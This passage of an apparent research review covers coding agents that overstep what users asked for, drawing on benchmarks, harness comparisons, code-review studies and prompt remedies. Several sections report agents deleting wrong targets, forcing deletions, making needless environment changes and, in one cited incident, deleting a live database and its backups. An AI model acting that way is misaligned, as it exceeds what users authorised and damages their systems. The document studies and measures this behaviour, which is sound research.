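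The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the main set of 500 scenarios, some prompts state the boundary, some only hint at it and some don't mention it. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, 14.4% of runs were overeager when the prompt didn't mention the boundary, only 2.6 percentage points more than when it was explicit. The gap for MiniMax-M2.7 was 3.1 points, and neither gap was statistically significant. Qu and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps, compared with the first test, to other features that vary between the 500 scenarios. Such variation adds noise, but it doesn't by itself shrink an average effect from 17 points to 3. More likely, the 76 hand-picked scenarios were unusually sensitive to the paragraph, or the explicit statements in the main set had less influence. Results from the smaller set also varied between runs. A repeat with MiniMax-M2.7 gave an overeager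 rate of 6.6% without the paragraph, compared with 21.1% the first time.

Leaving the boundary out of the prompt also has a drawback, because people can then disagree about where it lies. Two annotators checked 50 runs. One flagged 15 as overeager and the other flagged 19, while the program had flagged 25. The program's false alarms came mainly from one type of scenario, unsafe handling of temporary files, which makes up only 15 of the 500 scenarios.

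### How much depends on the harness?

The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses. When Do and colleagues asked agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash to run or test a function, the agents made needless changes to the environment in 53% of cases in OpenHands and 11% in smolagents. They failed the task about equally often in both, so the lower rate in smolagents doesn't come from doing less of the task. The researchers partly blame OpenHands' file tool, which gives the agent permission to write even when the task only requires reading.

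In OverEager-Gen, however, OpenHands had by far the lowest share of overeager runs of any harness. The table shows that share for the three models that Qu and colleagues tested in all four harnesses. Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
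| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The researchers describe the first three harnesses as permissive, and their rates range from 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands asks before continuing, and its rates range from 0.2% to 4.5%. It also completed slightly more tasks than the others (74.8%, compared with 69.9% to 73.5%), so giving up on tasks doesn't explain its lower rates. Qu and colleagues conclude that the permission policy determines which overeager actions occur. This is plausible, but harnesses also differ in their tools and standing instructions. A direct test would switch the policy on and off within one harness.

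The same seven researchers then built a second benchmark, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They ran five models in the same four harnesses, 500 times for each of the 20 combinations, and 19.5% of the runs were overeager. They estimate that the harness accounts for 56% of the variation between the combinations and the model for 21%. The remaining 23% comes from particular pairings, such as a model that behaves well in one harness and badly in another.

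These shares depend heavily on OpenHands, which had the highest rate in SNARE but the lowest in OverEager-Gen. It averaged 36.2% in SNARE, compared with 11.2% to 16.1% for the other three harnesses. A simple analysis of variance on the published rates attributes about 57% of the variation to the harness, close to the researchers' estimate. Without OpenHands, the harness's share falls to about 9% and the model's rises to about half. The result therefore reflects one unusual harness and doesn't show that the harness generally matters more than the model.

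With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the overeager rate in OpenHands rose from 1.1% on the first benchmark to 42.8% on the second. One reason is that SNARE also counts a run as overeager if the agent adds or deletes any file that the scenario didn't provide for, even if the user would have accepted the change. This rule catches real damage that the traps miss. But it also counts a leftover script the same as a deleted password file, so a harness in which agents tend to leave such scripts will score badly.

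SNARE also makes overeager actions more likely than they would be in ordinary work. It gives every type of scenario a minimum number of runs, then gives the remaining runs to the types that have triggered the most overeager actions so far. It adds pressure to each scenario, such as a claim that a demonstration starts in five minutes, or bait, such as a file containing a password. One addition, the sentence "Feel free to clean up anything else", arguably authorises some of the actions that then count against the agent. Only 26 scenarios triggered an overeager verdict in at least 80% of the combinations that ran them, and 11 of those contain text that explicitly or implicitly gives permission.

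Qu and colleagues say their figures show how often SNARE can provoke the behaviour, not how often it occurs. The same caution applies to OverEager-Gen, because all its scenarios contain a trap. An agent that oversteps in 20% of these runs may do so far less often in normal use, where most tasks involve nothing dangerous to delete. Comparisons between agents are more useful than the rates, but the two results for OpenHands show that even the ranking can depend on what counts as overstepping.

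### Doing too much, or acting on the wrong thing?

When a request is ambiguous, an agent may overstep because it guessed wrong about what the user meant. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from doing too much. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old branch called `login-test`. If the agent deletes `login-demo` instead, it has acted on the wrong target. If it deletes the right branch but forces the deletion, skipping the check for unsaved work, it has exceeded the scope of the request.

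The UnderSpecBench benchmark has 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Each task has 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name the target, and whether a mistake would affect only a contained test system or a shared, live one. The system and the correct action stay the same across a task's wordings, so only the wording can explain a change in behaviour. The agents ran without asking for permission before each action.

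The table gives shares of all runs. Ji and colleagues report the rate of runs that exceeded the scope, whether or not they also had a wrong target. Subtracting the runs with a wrong target leaves those that only did too much. OpenCode is another open-source harness.

| Harness and model | Correct action only | Wrong target | Only exceeded the scope | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 12.1% | 38.3% |
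| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 13.9% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 14.5% | 1.7% |

The agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs (the sum of the two middle columns). The headline figure of 55.8% to 67.8% covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Most of the runs with a wrong target also exceeded the scope, which is unsurprising, since an agent that picks the wrong object will often act in an area the user never mentioned. In roughly 8% to 15% of runs, the agent did too much without touching a wrong object.

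Unclear wording about the target reduced correctness the most. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were entirely correct. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one" where several objects fit, only 8.6% were correct, and in 75.1% the agent acted on a wrong target. Unclear wording about the action lowered the share of correct runs less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents still exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs with an exact target, so naming the object prevents many wrong guesses but doesn't stop an agent from doing more to it than requested.

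Agents acted about as often when a mistake would stay contained (65.5% of runs) as when it would spread to a shared or live system (64.0%), even though overstepping does the most harm in shared and live systems. Ji and colleagues mention PocketOS, a company whose agent was reportedly working in a test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups.

They recommend a harness that gives the agent an explicit way to ask the user. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, its own developer's harness, as in OpenCode. But it overstepped in about 32% of runs in both, so the extra questions didn't replace the harmful actions. It also took the correct action less often in Codex. The benchmark doesn't show whether the user's answer would have led to the right action, because it scores a question as a run without an action. *AM-Bench* (2026), which pairs each vague request with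 a complete version of the same task, points out that the benefit of asking depends on how much the missing information improves the runs in which the agent asks, so more questions don't necessarily produce a larger gain.

Even when an agent must ask permission before every action, the user may approve a harmful one. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests are no doubt harmless, but a user who approves nearly everything may also approve deleting the wrong branch.

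## What does extra code cost, and when is it wanted?

The harm from extra code that works is harder to see than the harm from an agent deleting the only copy of a password file. Someone has to review the extra code, it may contain a bug, it can obscure what the original developer intended, and later developers have to work around it. The evidence for these harms is uneven, and much of it concerns AI-written code in general rather than unneeded code specifically.

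### Review effort

Most teams review code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague checks before they are merged into the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that was trying to increase its number of merged pull requests. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number per engineer within a year, using AI. The company's records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

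The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using Cursor or Claude Code. They estimated what would have happened anyway from colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output per active developer roughly doubled by April 2026, and the main estimate links AI use to an increase of about 1.5 times. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

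Pull requests across the company increased 3.1-fold while reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
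| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median length of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Surplus code is probably a minor cause of the extra load. Most of that load came from the greater number of pull requests, many of them for features and bug fixes that the company presumably wanted. The typical pull request also got longer, but the study doesn't examine whether the added lines were necessary.

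Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same developer in the same month. The comparison adjusts for length, so the delay can't simply be attributed to longer code. He and colleagues suggest that the labelled changes may be more complex in ways they couldn't measure. Their study shows that human attention has become scarce, which makes time spent reviewing needless lines a bigger problem, but it doesn't measure how much review time a needless line takes.

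Extra tests don't necessarily reduce the reviewer's work either. Wang and colleagues point out that when an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The reviewer then has to check both the code and whether the tests match what the user wanted.

### Would maintainers merge the code?

A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they consider more than the tests measure. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review agents' patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or a model had written each patch.

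The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, scores 50%. On this scale, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

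The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't work properly, it broke unrelated code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. METR charts these reasons by model but doesn't give overall counts. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of the additional passing patches for quality alone. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

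Functional faults also caused "a meaningful chunk" of rejections, according to METR, as quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul observes in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that few rejections were for breaking unrelated code, the reason closest to harm from exceeding the scope.

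These categories don't show how many patches the maintainers rejected for overengineering, because a needless change that breaks nothing would count as poor quality, just as bad style would. METR also removed leftover debugging files before the review, so those files couldn't cause a rejection.

A smaller study suggests that reviewers often object to what is missing from a patch. In *Research Update* (2025), METR staff examined 15 patches that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large open-source projects. None was ready to merge. Four passed the human developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation and three had formatting or similar faults. Two of the four had other quality problems, a category that includes verbosity, and one had a functional fault. All 11 patches that failed the tests had functional faults, and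 seven also had other quality problems.

The staff estimated that a passing patch would need another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task. Much of that work would be writing tests and documentation, so the estimate doesn't measure the time needed to remove surplus code.

The reasons for rejection are even less clear in everyday projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 480 rejected pull requests in which agents had tried to fix performance problems. In 61% of them, nobody gave a reason. The stated reason was a regression or incorrect code in 8%, the design in 6%, and doubt about the performance benefit in another 6%.

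### Does extra code cause more defects?

Every added line of code can contain a mistake. For example, an unnecessary guard in the message decoder made the program produce wrong records. Individual cases like this don't establish how often unnecessary code causes defects.

Jiang and colleagues cite older research that found more defects in code that changes often, and other work showing that large changes are harder to review well. These findings are a reason for caution, but they don't measure the effect of needless code. Developers may change a file often because it is difficult or already full of bugs, in which case the changes are partly a symptom of those problems. That is quite different from a model adding an unnecessary check to a simple function.

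The direct evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied is mildly reassuring. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes addressed old bugs or new ones in AI-written code. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage. Their measures would also miss most surplus code, since developers rarely undo a working change just because it is too long.

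### Is the code harder to understand and change later?

Rewriting code can erase evidence of the design decisions behind it. For instance, a later developer who sees only GPT-5.5's rewrite of the function that recorded processor use may not realise that it mattered to save each measurement as it arrived.

The wider evidence is mixed. He et al. cite a study by Martin-Lopez et al., which found that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of the code and their sense of owning it. They also cite work linking AI-written code to more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. But they also cite a controlled experiment by Borg et al., in which developers took over code that others had written with AI help. The experiment did not find that code harder to maintain.

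Both kinds of result could be right, because a developer may understand generated code less well than their own, while a newcomer finds it no harder to change than other unfamiliar code. Neither result isolates the effect of surplus code, since code can be lean or bloated whether or not AI helped write it.

In SlopCodeBench, where agents extended their own programs, longer programs tended to cost more to extend. But programs can be long because they do more, as well as because they contain waste, so the higher cost may not be entirely due to unnecessary code.

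### When is a broader change better?

Software developer Nolan Lawson argues in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now* that a small patch can leave the real fault in place. He finds that an agent told to review code, fix the problems and repeat tends to add one special case per bug until the code is a mess. He compares this to early astronomers, who corrected each error in a planet's predicted path by adding another circle to their model of the solar system. Their predictions improved, but the model became more complicated, and putting the sun at the centre would have simplified it.

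Lawson therefore suggests asking whether the program has a fundamental flaw that developers should fix before the individual bugs. His example is replacing a website that keeps a single page open and rewrites it with one that loads a new page at each click, which avoids bugs such as a broken back button or a lost scroll position. This change would take far more edits than repairing the button, so a measure such as excess edit distance would penalise it heavily.

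This is a good argument for some large changes, but not for most of the extra code that models write. Lawson wants changes that make a program simpler, and he says agents are bad at finding them. Most of the large bug fixes that Zhu and colleagues audited contained unnecessary edits. Lawson also accepts that a fix adds lines, may introduce new bugs and can make the code harder to understand, so some unlikely bugs aren't worth fixing.

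Tidying nearby code is another accepted reason to go beyond a minimal fix, and even Fowler's strict rule against speculative features allows it. A developer who has just worked out what a confusing function does is well placed to clean it up. But the reviewer may reasonably prefer the clean-up in a separate pull request, because a one-line fix is harder to check among 40 renamed variables.

Users sometimes want code they didn't ask for. Wang and colleagues note that people may give only a high-level aim and want the agent to explore, for example when they need a quick prototype, and at other times want a precise, local change. Someone who asks for a rough budgeting app to see what is possible may welcome an unrequested chart, but the same chart would be out of scope in a fix for a rounding error.

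A more radical objection is that untidy code will stop mattering once agents do the maintenance. METR's 2025 study raises the possibility that standards for documentation and code quality matter less for systems that have better short-term memory and type faster than people. METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because those standards seem useful to anyone working on a large and complex project. Lawson says the prediction may come true but he hasn't seen it happen yet.

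Maintainers also disagree about quality, since they rejected almost a third of the human patches. Ritter attributes some rejections of AI patches to personal opinion about style. One maintainer may therefore accept a patch that another considers bloated, even within the same project.

### The same check in two places

Input checks show most clearly why nobody can judge a piece of code as surplus by looking at it alone. Suppose a bank's program contains these two functions:

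```python
def withdraw(account, amount):      # public: other programs call this
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
    account.balance = _subtract(account.balance, amount)

def _subtract(balance, amount):     # private: only withdraw calls this
    return balance - amount
```

The check in `withdraw` is necessary because without it, a customer with a balance of 100 could withdraw −50 and end up with 150. It is part of the task even if the request says only "write a function for withdrawals", since a competent developer would expect bad input at a public interface.

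Now suppose a model copies the same two lines into `_subtract`. The copied lines have no effect, because `withdraw` has already rejected every amount that would trigger them. A reader still has to work out why they are there, and might wrongly conclude that some other code passes negative amounts. But if a developer later writes a nightly import that calls `_subtract` directly, the program needs a check again, either in the import or in `_subtract`. Whether the check is needed depends on the code that calls `_subtract`, so a model can't determine this from the function alone.

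In a real example METR published in 2025, a developer of stdlib, a JavaScript library, requested a function that extracts the part of a text between two positions and counts an emoji as one character even when the computer stores it as several. The human version doesn't check the types of its inputs, while the agent's version starts with three checks that raise an error unless the inputs are a text and two whole numbers.

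The request placed the function in a folder called `base`, which suggests a building block for other functions. If so, the three checks are probably unnecessary, since those other functions could do the checking themselves. The checks would be useful in a function that outsiders call directly, because the human version returns an empty text without warning if a caller passes the word "two" as the starting position.

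The agent also wrote a fourth check, for when the function counts zero characters in the text. The function calculates that count by adding one to the number of breaks between characters, so the count is always at least one and the check is useless regardless of where the function is or what calls it.

Whether code is excess therefore often depends on the request and the codebase. A model told to leave out all input checks would omit the one `withdraw` needs, while a model that always adds them would clutter `_subtract`.

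### What remains unmeasured

Benchmark designers disagree about whether to count surplus changes. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that judges whether a patch is fit to merge, including whether it stays within the scope of the task. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for projects they maintain and define what "mergeable" means in each. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Letting maintainers define "mergeable" suits a standard that varies between projects, but it also builds in each maintainer's personal taste.

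*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It instructs the model that judges code quality neither to reward nor to penalise unrelated extra work, and to ignore protective code beyond what the task requires. An agent could add an unrelated feature to a bug fix without losing points for it.

The largest gap in the evidence is how surplus code affects long-term maintenance. The study by He and colleagues followed one company for 28 months but measured neither maintainability nor surplus code. The experiment by Borg and colleagues tested the effect of AI assistance, not of surplus code. A direct test would start with two versions of a program that behave identically, one as an agent left it and one with the surplus removed. Researchers would randomly assign developers or agents to a version, ask for the same series of changes over several months,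 and compare the time taken and the bugs introduced.

Such a test would still leave out the possible benefits of extra code. An unrequested guard may prevent a failure years later, but none of these studies measures how often that happens.

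## Does asking for less code work?

Asking for a small change works well for short bug fixes. Adding one clause to the request cut unnecessary changes by a third on average, and the models fixed slightly more bugs. There is less evidence for agents that work through whole projects, and some of it suggests that such instructions have little effect.

### One extra clause

Zhu and colleagues ran all 50 model settings again on the same 400 tasks, adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. They changed nothing else in the prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of this instruction.

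The average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, or from roughly 25 surplus tokens to 16 for a function of median length. It fell in all 50 settings. Added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6% overall but rose in seven settings. Pass@1 rose by 2.3 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1), with increases in 40 settings and decreases in nine.

The table gives the results for some of the models, all with reasoning on.

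| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the instruction | Pass@1, plain request | Pass@1, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.344 | 0.165 | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.265 | 0.218 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.145 | 0.077 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
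| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 91.2% | 92.0% |

The OpenAI models, which rewrote the most code, also improved the most. But GPT-5.5 with the instruction still had more than twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.6 without it, so the choice of model can matter more than the instruction.

The effect on any one model is less certain than the average effect. The researchers repeated the test on three models, with eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the excess fell by 17% to 31%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, it fell by 17%, compared with 41% in the main test.

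The averages cover only passing repairs, but differences in which repairs passed can't explain much of the fall. Even if every additional passing repair had an excess of zero, the average would have fallen only to about 0.19.

The higher pass rate is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads the model to treat the existing code as something to preserve rather than as a draft to improve. The design of the tasks probably helps too, because the only faults are planted ones and almost any line the model leaves alone is therefore correct. In a real project, the code around a bug may also be wrong, and an instruction to preserve it could then produce the kind of narrow patch that Lawson warns about. Part of the effect may also come from the instruction counteracting the word "complete" in the plain request, so the effect could be smaller for a request that says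 only "fix".

Zhu and colleagues also tried three other instructions on one model, Qwen3-14B.

| Instruction | Excess | Added complexity | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.317 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 0.249 | 80.3% |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 0.086 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 0.130 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 0.060 | 79.3% |

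The three-line limit produced the smallest repairs, but it suits this benchmark unusually well because every reference fix changes at most two lines. A user with a real bug rarely knows how many lines the fix needs. Telling the model to locate the bug first is more practical, and it cut the excess by more than half. This suggests that models rewrite code partly because they haven't located the bug. The pass rates are too close to rank the instructions, since the best and worst differ by only nine tasks out of 400.

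Five open models behaved similarly with the original preservation instruction. Their average excess fell from 0.176 to 0.121, and the share of repairs that counted as over-edited fell from about 72% to 57%, so most repairs were still larger than necessary. A request for minimal edits also helped every model in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*.

### Why systems told to be brief still write long patches

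Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Refine After Generation*. They collected the patches of 28 repair systems from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and read each system's papers and code to see whether its prompts ask for small changes.

| Instruction to keep patches small | Lines changed, compared with the developers' patch | Net lines added, compared with the developers' patch |
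|---|---|---|
| Explicit | +208.83% | +168.05% |
| Implicit | +49.65% | +9.56% |
| None | +191.39% | +194.09% |

The baseline is the patch the project's developers wrote for the same issue. For each issue a system resolved, the researchers divided the number of lines its patch added or deleted by the number in the developers' patch, then averaged these ratios and subtracted 100%. A score of zero would mean that the system's patches changed as many lines on average as the developers' did, and +208.83% means that they changed about three times as many.

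An average of ratios is sensitive to a few extreme patches. Suppose a system resolves 100 issues and matches the length of the developers' patch on 99 of them. If it changes 400 lines on the last issue, where the developers changed two, its score is +199%.

A few systems also have a large effect on the group averages. Averaging the published figures for individual systems reproduces both columns of the table to within rounding if five systems had an explicit instruction (Refact, Cortexa, PatchPilot, Lingxi and SWE-Exp), three had an implicit one (Agentless, AutoCodeRover and Navie) and 15 had none. This grouping is an inference, and it leaves out the four systems with the most oversized patches and a fifth whose language model is not listed.

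Among the five systems with an explicit instruction, Refact scores +654% and the other four average +97%. More than half of Refact's successful patches also contain edits to tests or to scripts that reproduce the bug, which add to its total. Among the systems without one, three versions of SWE-agent average +477% and the other 12 systems average +120%. The medians of the two groups are close, at +118% and +127%, so the typical system changes a little over twice as many lines as the developers, whether or not its prompts ask for small patches. With only five systems in one group, though, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

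The two studies don't contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues changed one clause and kept the model and the task the same. Luo and colleagues compared systems that also use different models, tools and search methods, and describe their findings as associations, not causes. If some developers added the instruction because their system wrote long patches, the instruction would look useless in this comparison even if it helped. The small patches from the three systems with an implicit instruction are also weak evidence that hinting works, because those systems may write small patches for other reasons. Agentless, for example, follows a fixed and fairly simple sequence of steps.

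An instruction to keep the original code may also have less effect on an agent than on a model that returns a single repaired function. An agent may try several fixes, and TRIM showed that edits from abandoned attempts often stay in the patch. The instruction doesn't necessarily make the agent remove them. In line with this, the systems that revise a patch repeatedly averaged +406%, compared with +96% for those that don't.

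Other written limits have had mixed effects on agents in controlled tests. Do and colleagues tested rules, and Qu and colleagues tested statements of what the user had authorised.

A direct test would run one agent with one model on the same real issues, with and without the preservation instruction, several times each. The researchers would count lines in the fix separately from leftover scripts, since the instruction might reduce only one of them. They could also give the instruction just before the agent submits its patch, to see whether it has more effect then than when the agent reads it many steps earlier.

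### A list of habits to avoid

The prompt experiment in SlopCodeBench comes closer to this test because it changes the prompt while keeping the model and harness the same. But its agents build new programs, and the prompt contains much more than a request for brevity.

Orlanski and colleagues compared a standard prompt, which instructs the agent to implement the specification completely and doesn't mention style, with an "anti-slop" prompt. The anti-slop prompt instructs the agent to minimise habits such as abnormal defensive checks, variables used only once, comments that a human wouldn't add, trivial wrappers, heavy nesting and large numbers of helper functions. It also forbids "god functions", which do far too much. Each table cell gives the result with the standard prompt, then with the anti-slop prompt, averaged over all checkpoints.

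| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

These are large improvements. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project in the study (0.34) and almost as concise (0.19). Part of the gain is unsurprising, because the prompt's ban on oversized functions targets almost exactly what the erosion score measures. Neither score measures overengineering directly, so it's unclear how much of it the prompt removed.

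The programs started out cleaner, but their scores still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced programs that ended up cleaner than they began. The paper gives conflicting figures for the largest initial reduction in erosion, about a third in one place and 62.3% in another, but it is consistent about the later decline in quality.

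Forgetting can't explain the decline, because the agent received the prompt again at every checkpoint. One possible cause is an instruction in the prompt, from the second checkpoint on, to "focus only on adding in the new features/changes below". That is a sensible rule against scope creep, but it could also discourage the agent from reorganising code that no longer suits the program. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test a version without this line.

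The prompt also lowered correctness. GPT-5.5 solved 18 of the 196 checkpoints instead of 29, and all three models passed the core tests on fewer checkpoints. In the bug-fix experiment, by contrast, the pass rate rose slightly. The difference may be because the preservation instruction protects working code, while the anti-slop prompt discourages checks that the agent might need. For example, an agent trying to avoid "extra defensive checks" might leave out one that the hidden error-handling tests require. The paper doesn't break down the failures by prompt in a way that would confirm this. Each model also seems to have been run only once per prompt, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

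A third prompt combined the same list of habits to minimise with instructions to plan first, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. It improved quality less than the anti-slop prompt did for all three models. It slightly raised the share of checkpoints where the core tests passed, but GPT-5.5 again solved only 8.2% of checkpoints outright. None of the Claude models were run with either alternative prompt, although their code was among the most eroded with the standard one.

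### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic's guide, which includes the sample wording against needless features and abstractions, also advises users who want more than the basics to ask for it, for instance by adding a request for as many relevant features as possible to "Create an analytics dashboard". It also notes that "Can you suggest some changes" may produce only suggestions, whereas "Change this function to improve its performance" tells the model to edit the code.

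The guide offers an optional paragraph for the standing instructions that tells the model not to change files unless the user clearly asks, and to provide information and recommendations when the request is ambiguous. This could prevent the kind of damage that agents did when someone vaguely asked them to tidy a folder. It wouldn't help much with GPT-5.4's 60-line repair, because the user had asked for a repair and the problem was how long the repair was.

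The guide also recommends giving a reason for an instruction, because the model can then apply the instruction to cases its wording doesn't cover. A user might write, "Keep the patch small, because a colleague has to review every line by hand." For formatting, the guide advises saying what the model should do instead of what it shouldn't. The preservation instruction takes this positive form, while the anti-slop prompt is mostly a list of things to avoid. Yan and colleagues observed that models tend to ignore prohibitions, which fits this advice, but none of these experiments tested the same limit in both forms.

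An instruction that suits one model can be too strong for another. According to the guide, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to standing instructions than earlier models did, so emphatic wording meant to correct too little tool use may now cause too much. Similarly, a paragraph against heavy formatting can lead Claude Fable 5.1 to leave out structure that the content needs. A rule against defensive checks could likewise lead a model to remove a necessary one.

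Anthropic has separate prompting pages for its models, including notes on task scope for Claude Opus 5 and on initiative and scope for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It advises users to retest wording written for one model before using it with another. This advice is useful, but it comes without figures for how much the wording changes the code.

### Shortening the patch afterwards

An alternative is to let an agent fix the bug first and shorten the patch later. TRIM does this by deleting edits and running tests. RECAP, the tool that Luo and colleagues built, has a language model rewrite the patch in three steps:

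1. A collector gathers the issue description, the relevant code, the agent's patch and, if available, the tests.
2. A filter decides which patches to shorten. It can pass on every patch, or ask a language model to hold back those that are already minimal or risky to change.
3. A refiner, based on the open model Qwen3.5-27B, writes a shorter version.

If tests are available, RECAP can run them on the shorter version and go back to the original when they fail.

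The refiner learned from 5,540 examples. In most of them, another model had taken a concise patch by a project's developers and either lengthened it with needless wrappers, special cases and rewrites, or replaced it with a long patch of its own. The refiner learned to recover the developers' concise patch. Some examples started with a patch that was already concise, to teach the refiner when to change nothing.

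Rewriting can shorten code that deletion can't. In one patch, an agent handled four security settings with four nearly identical `if` blocks. RECAP replaced them with a single loop that did the same thing. TRIM would have had to keep all four blocks if the tests covered them.

The researchers applied RECAP to the patches of four systems on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the same patches. Each cell gives the number of issues resolved, then the number of changed lines compared with the developers' patch.

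| System | Original patch | Prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 | RECAP on every patch | RECAP with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 (+18%) | 215 (+1%) | 258 (−10%) | 280 (−8%) |
| SWE-agent | 333 (+691%) | 303 (+42%) | 357 (+25%) | 375 (+52%) |
| Moatless | 354 (+133%) | 310 (+22%) | 350 (+5%) | 378 (+14%) |
| OpenHands | 359 (+127%) | 330 (+8%) | 363 (−3%) | 382 (+15%) |

Asking for less code can work on real projects when the request is a separate step. The prompted model removed most of the excess from every system's patches, but each system's patches then resolved 29 to 44 fewer issues. RECAP made the patches even shorter without this loss.

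In RECAP's totals, the patches it repaired offset those it broke. When it rewrote every patch, it broke 93 of the 1,300 that had worked, or about 7%, and repaired 121 that had failed. Luo and colleagues infer from the repairs that surplus edits had been stopping some patches from working. But the refiner also sees the issue and the code, so it may have repaired those patches by attempting the bug a second time. Comparing RECAP with a second attempt that has no instruction to shorten the patch would distinguish the two explanations.

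The last column overstates how well RECAP would do in ordinary use, because in that setting it chose between the original and the shorter patch using the same benchmark tests that determine whether an issue counts as resolved. It therefore couldn't replace a working patch with a broken one, and it kept every rewrite that happened to fix a failing patch. A developer would have only the project's existing tests, which may not cover the new behaviour.

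After the refiner was trained only to imitate the concise patches, its edits left an average of 276 issues resolved per system, fewer than the 293 left by the same model without training. A second stage trained it to prefer the developers' patches over its own longer ones, which raised the average to 332.

### When a reviewer makes the patch longer

A second agent could also review the work. A human reviewer might object to needless code, but an agent looking for problems can also find reasons to add more.

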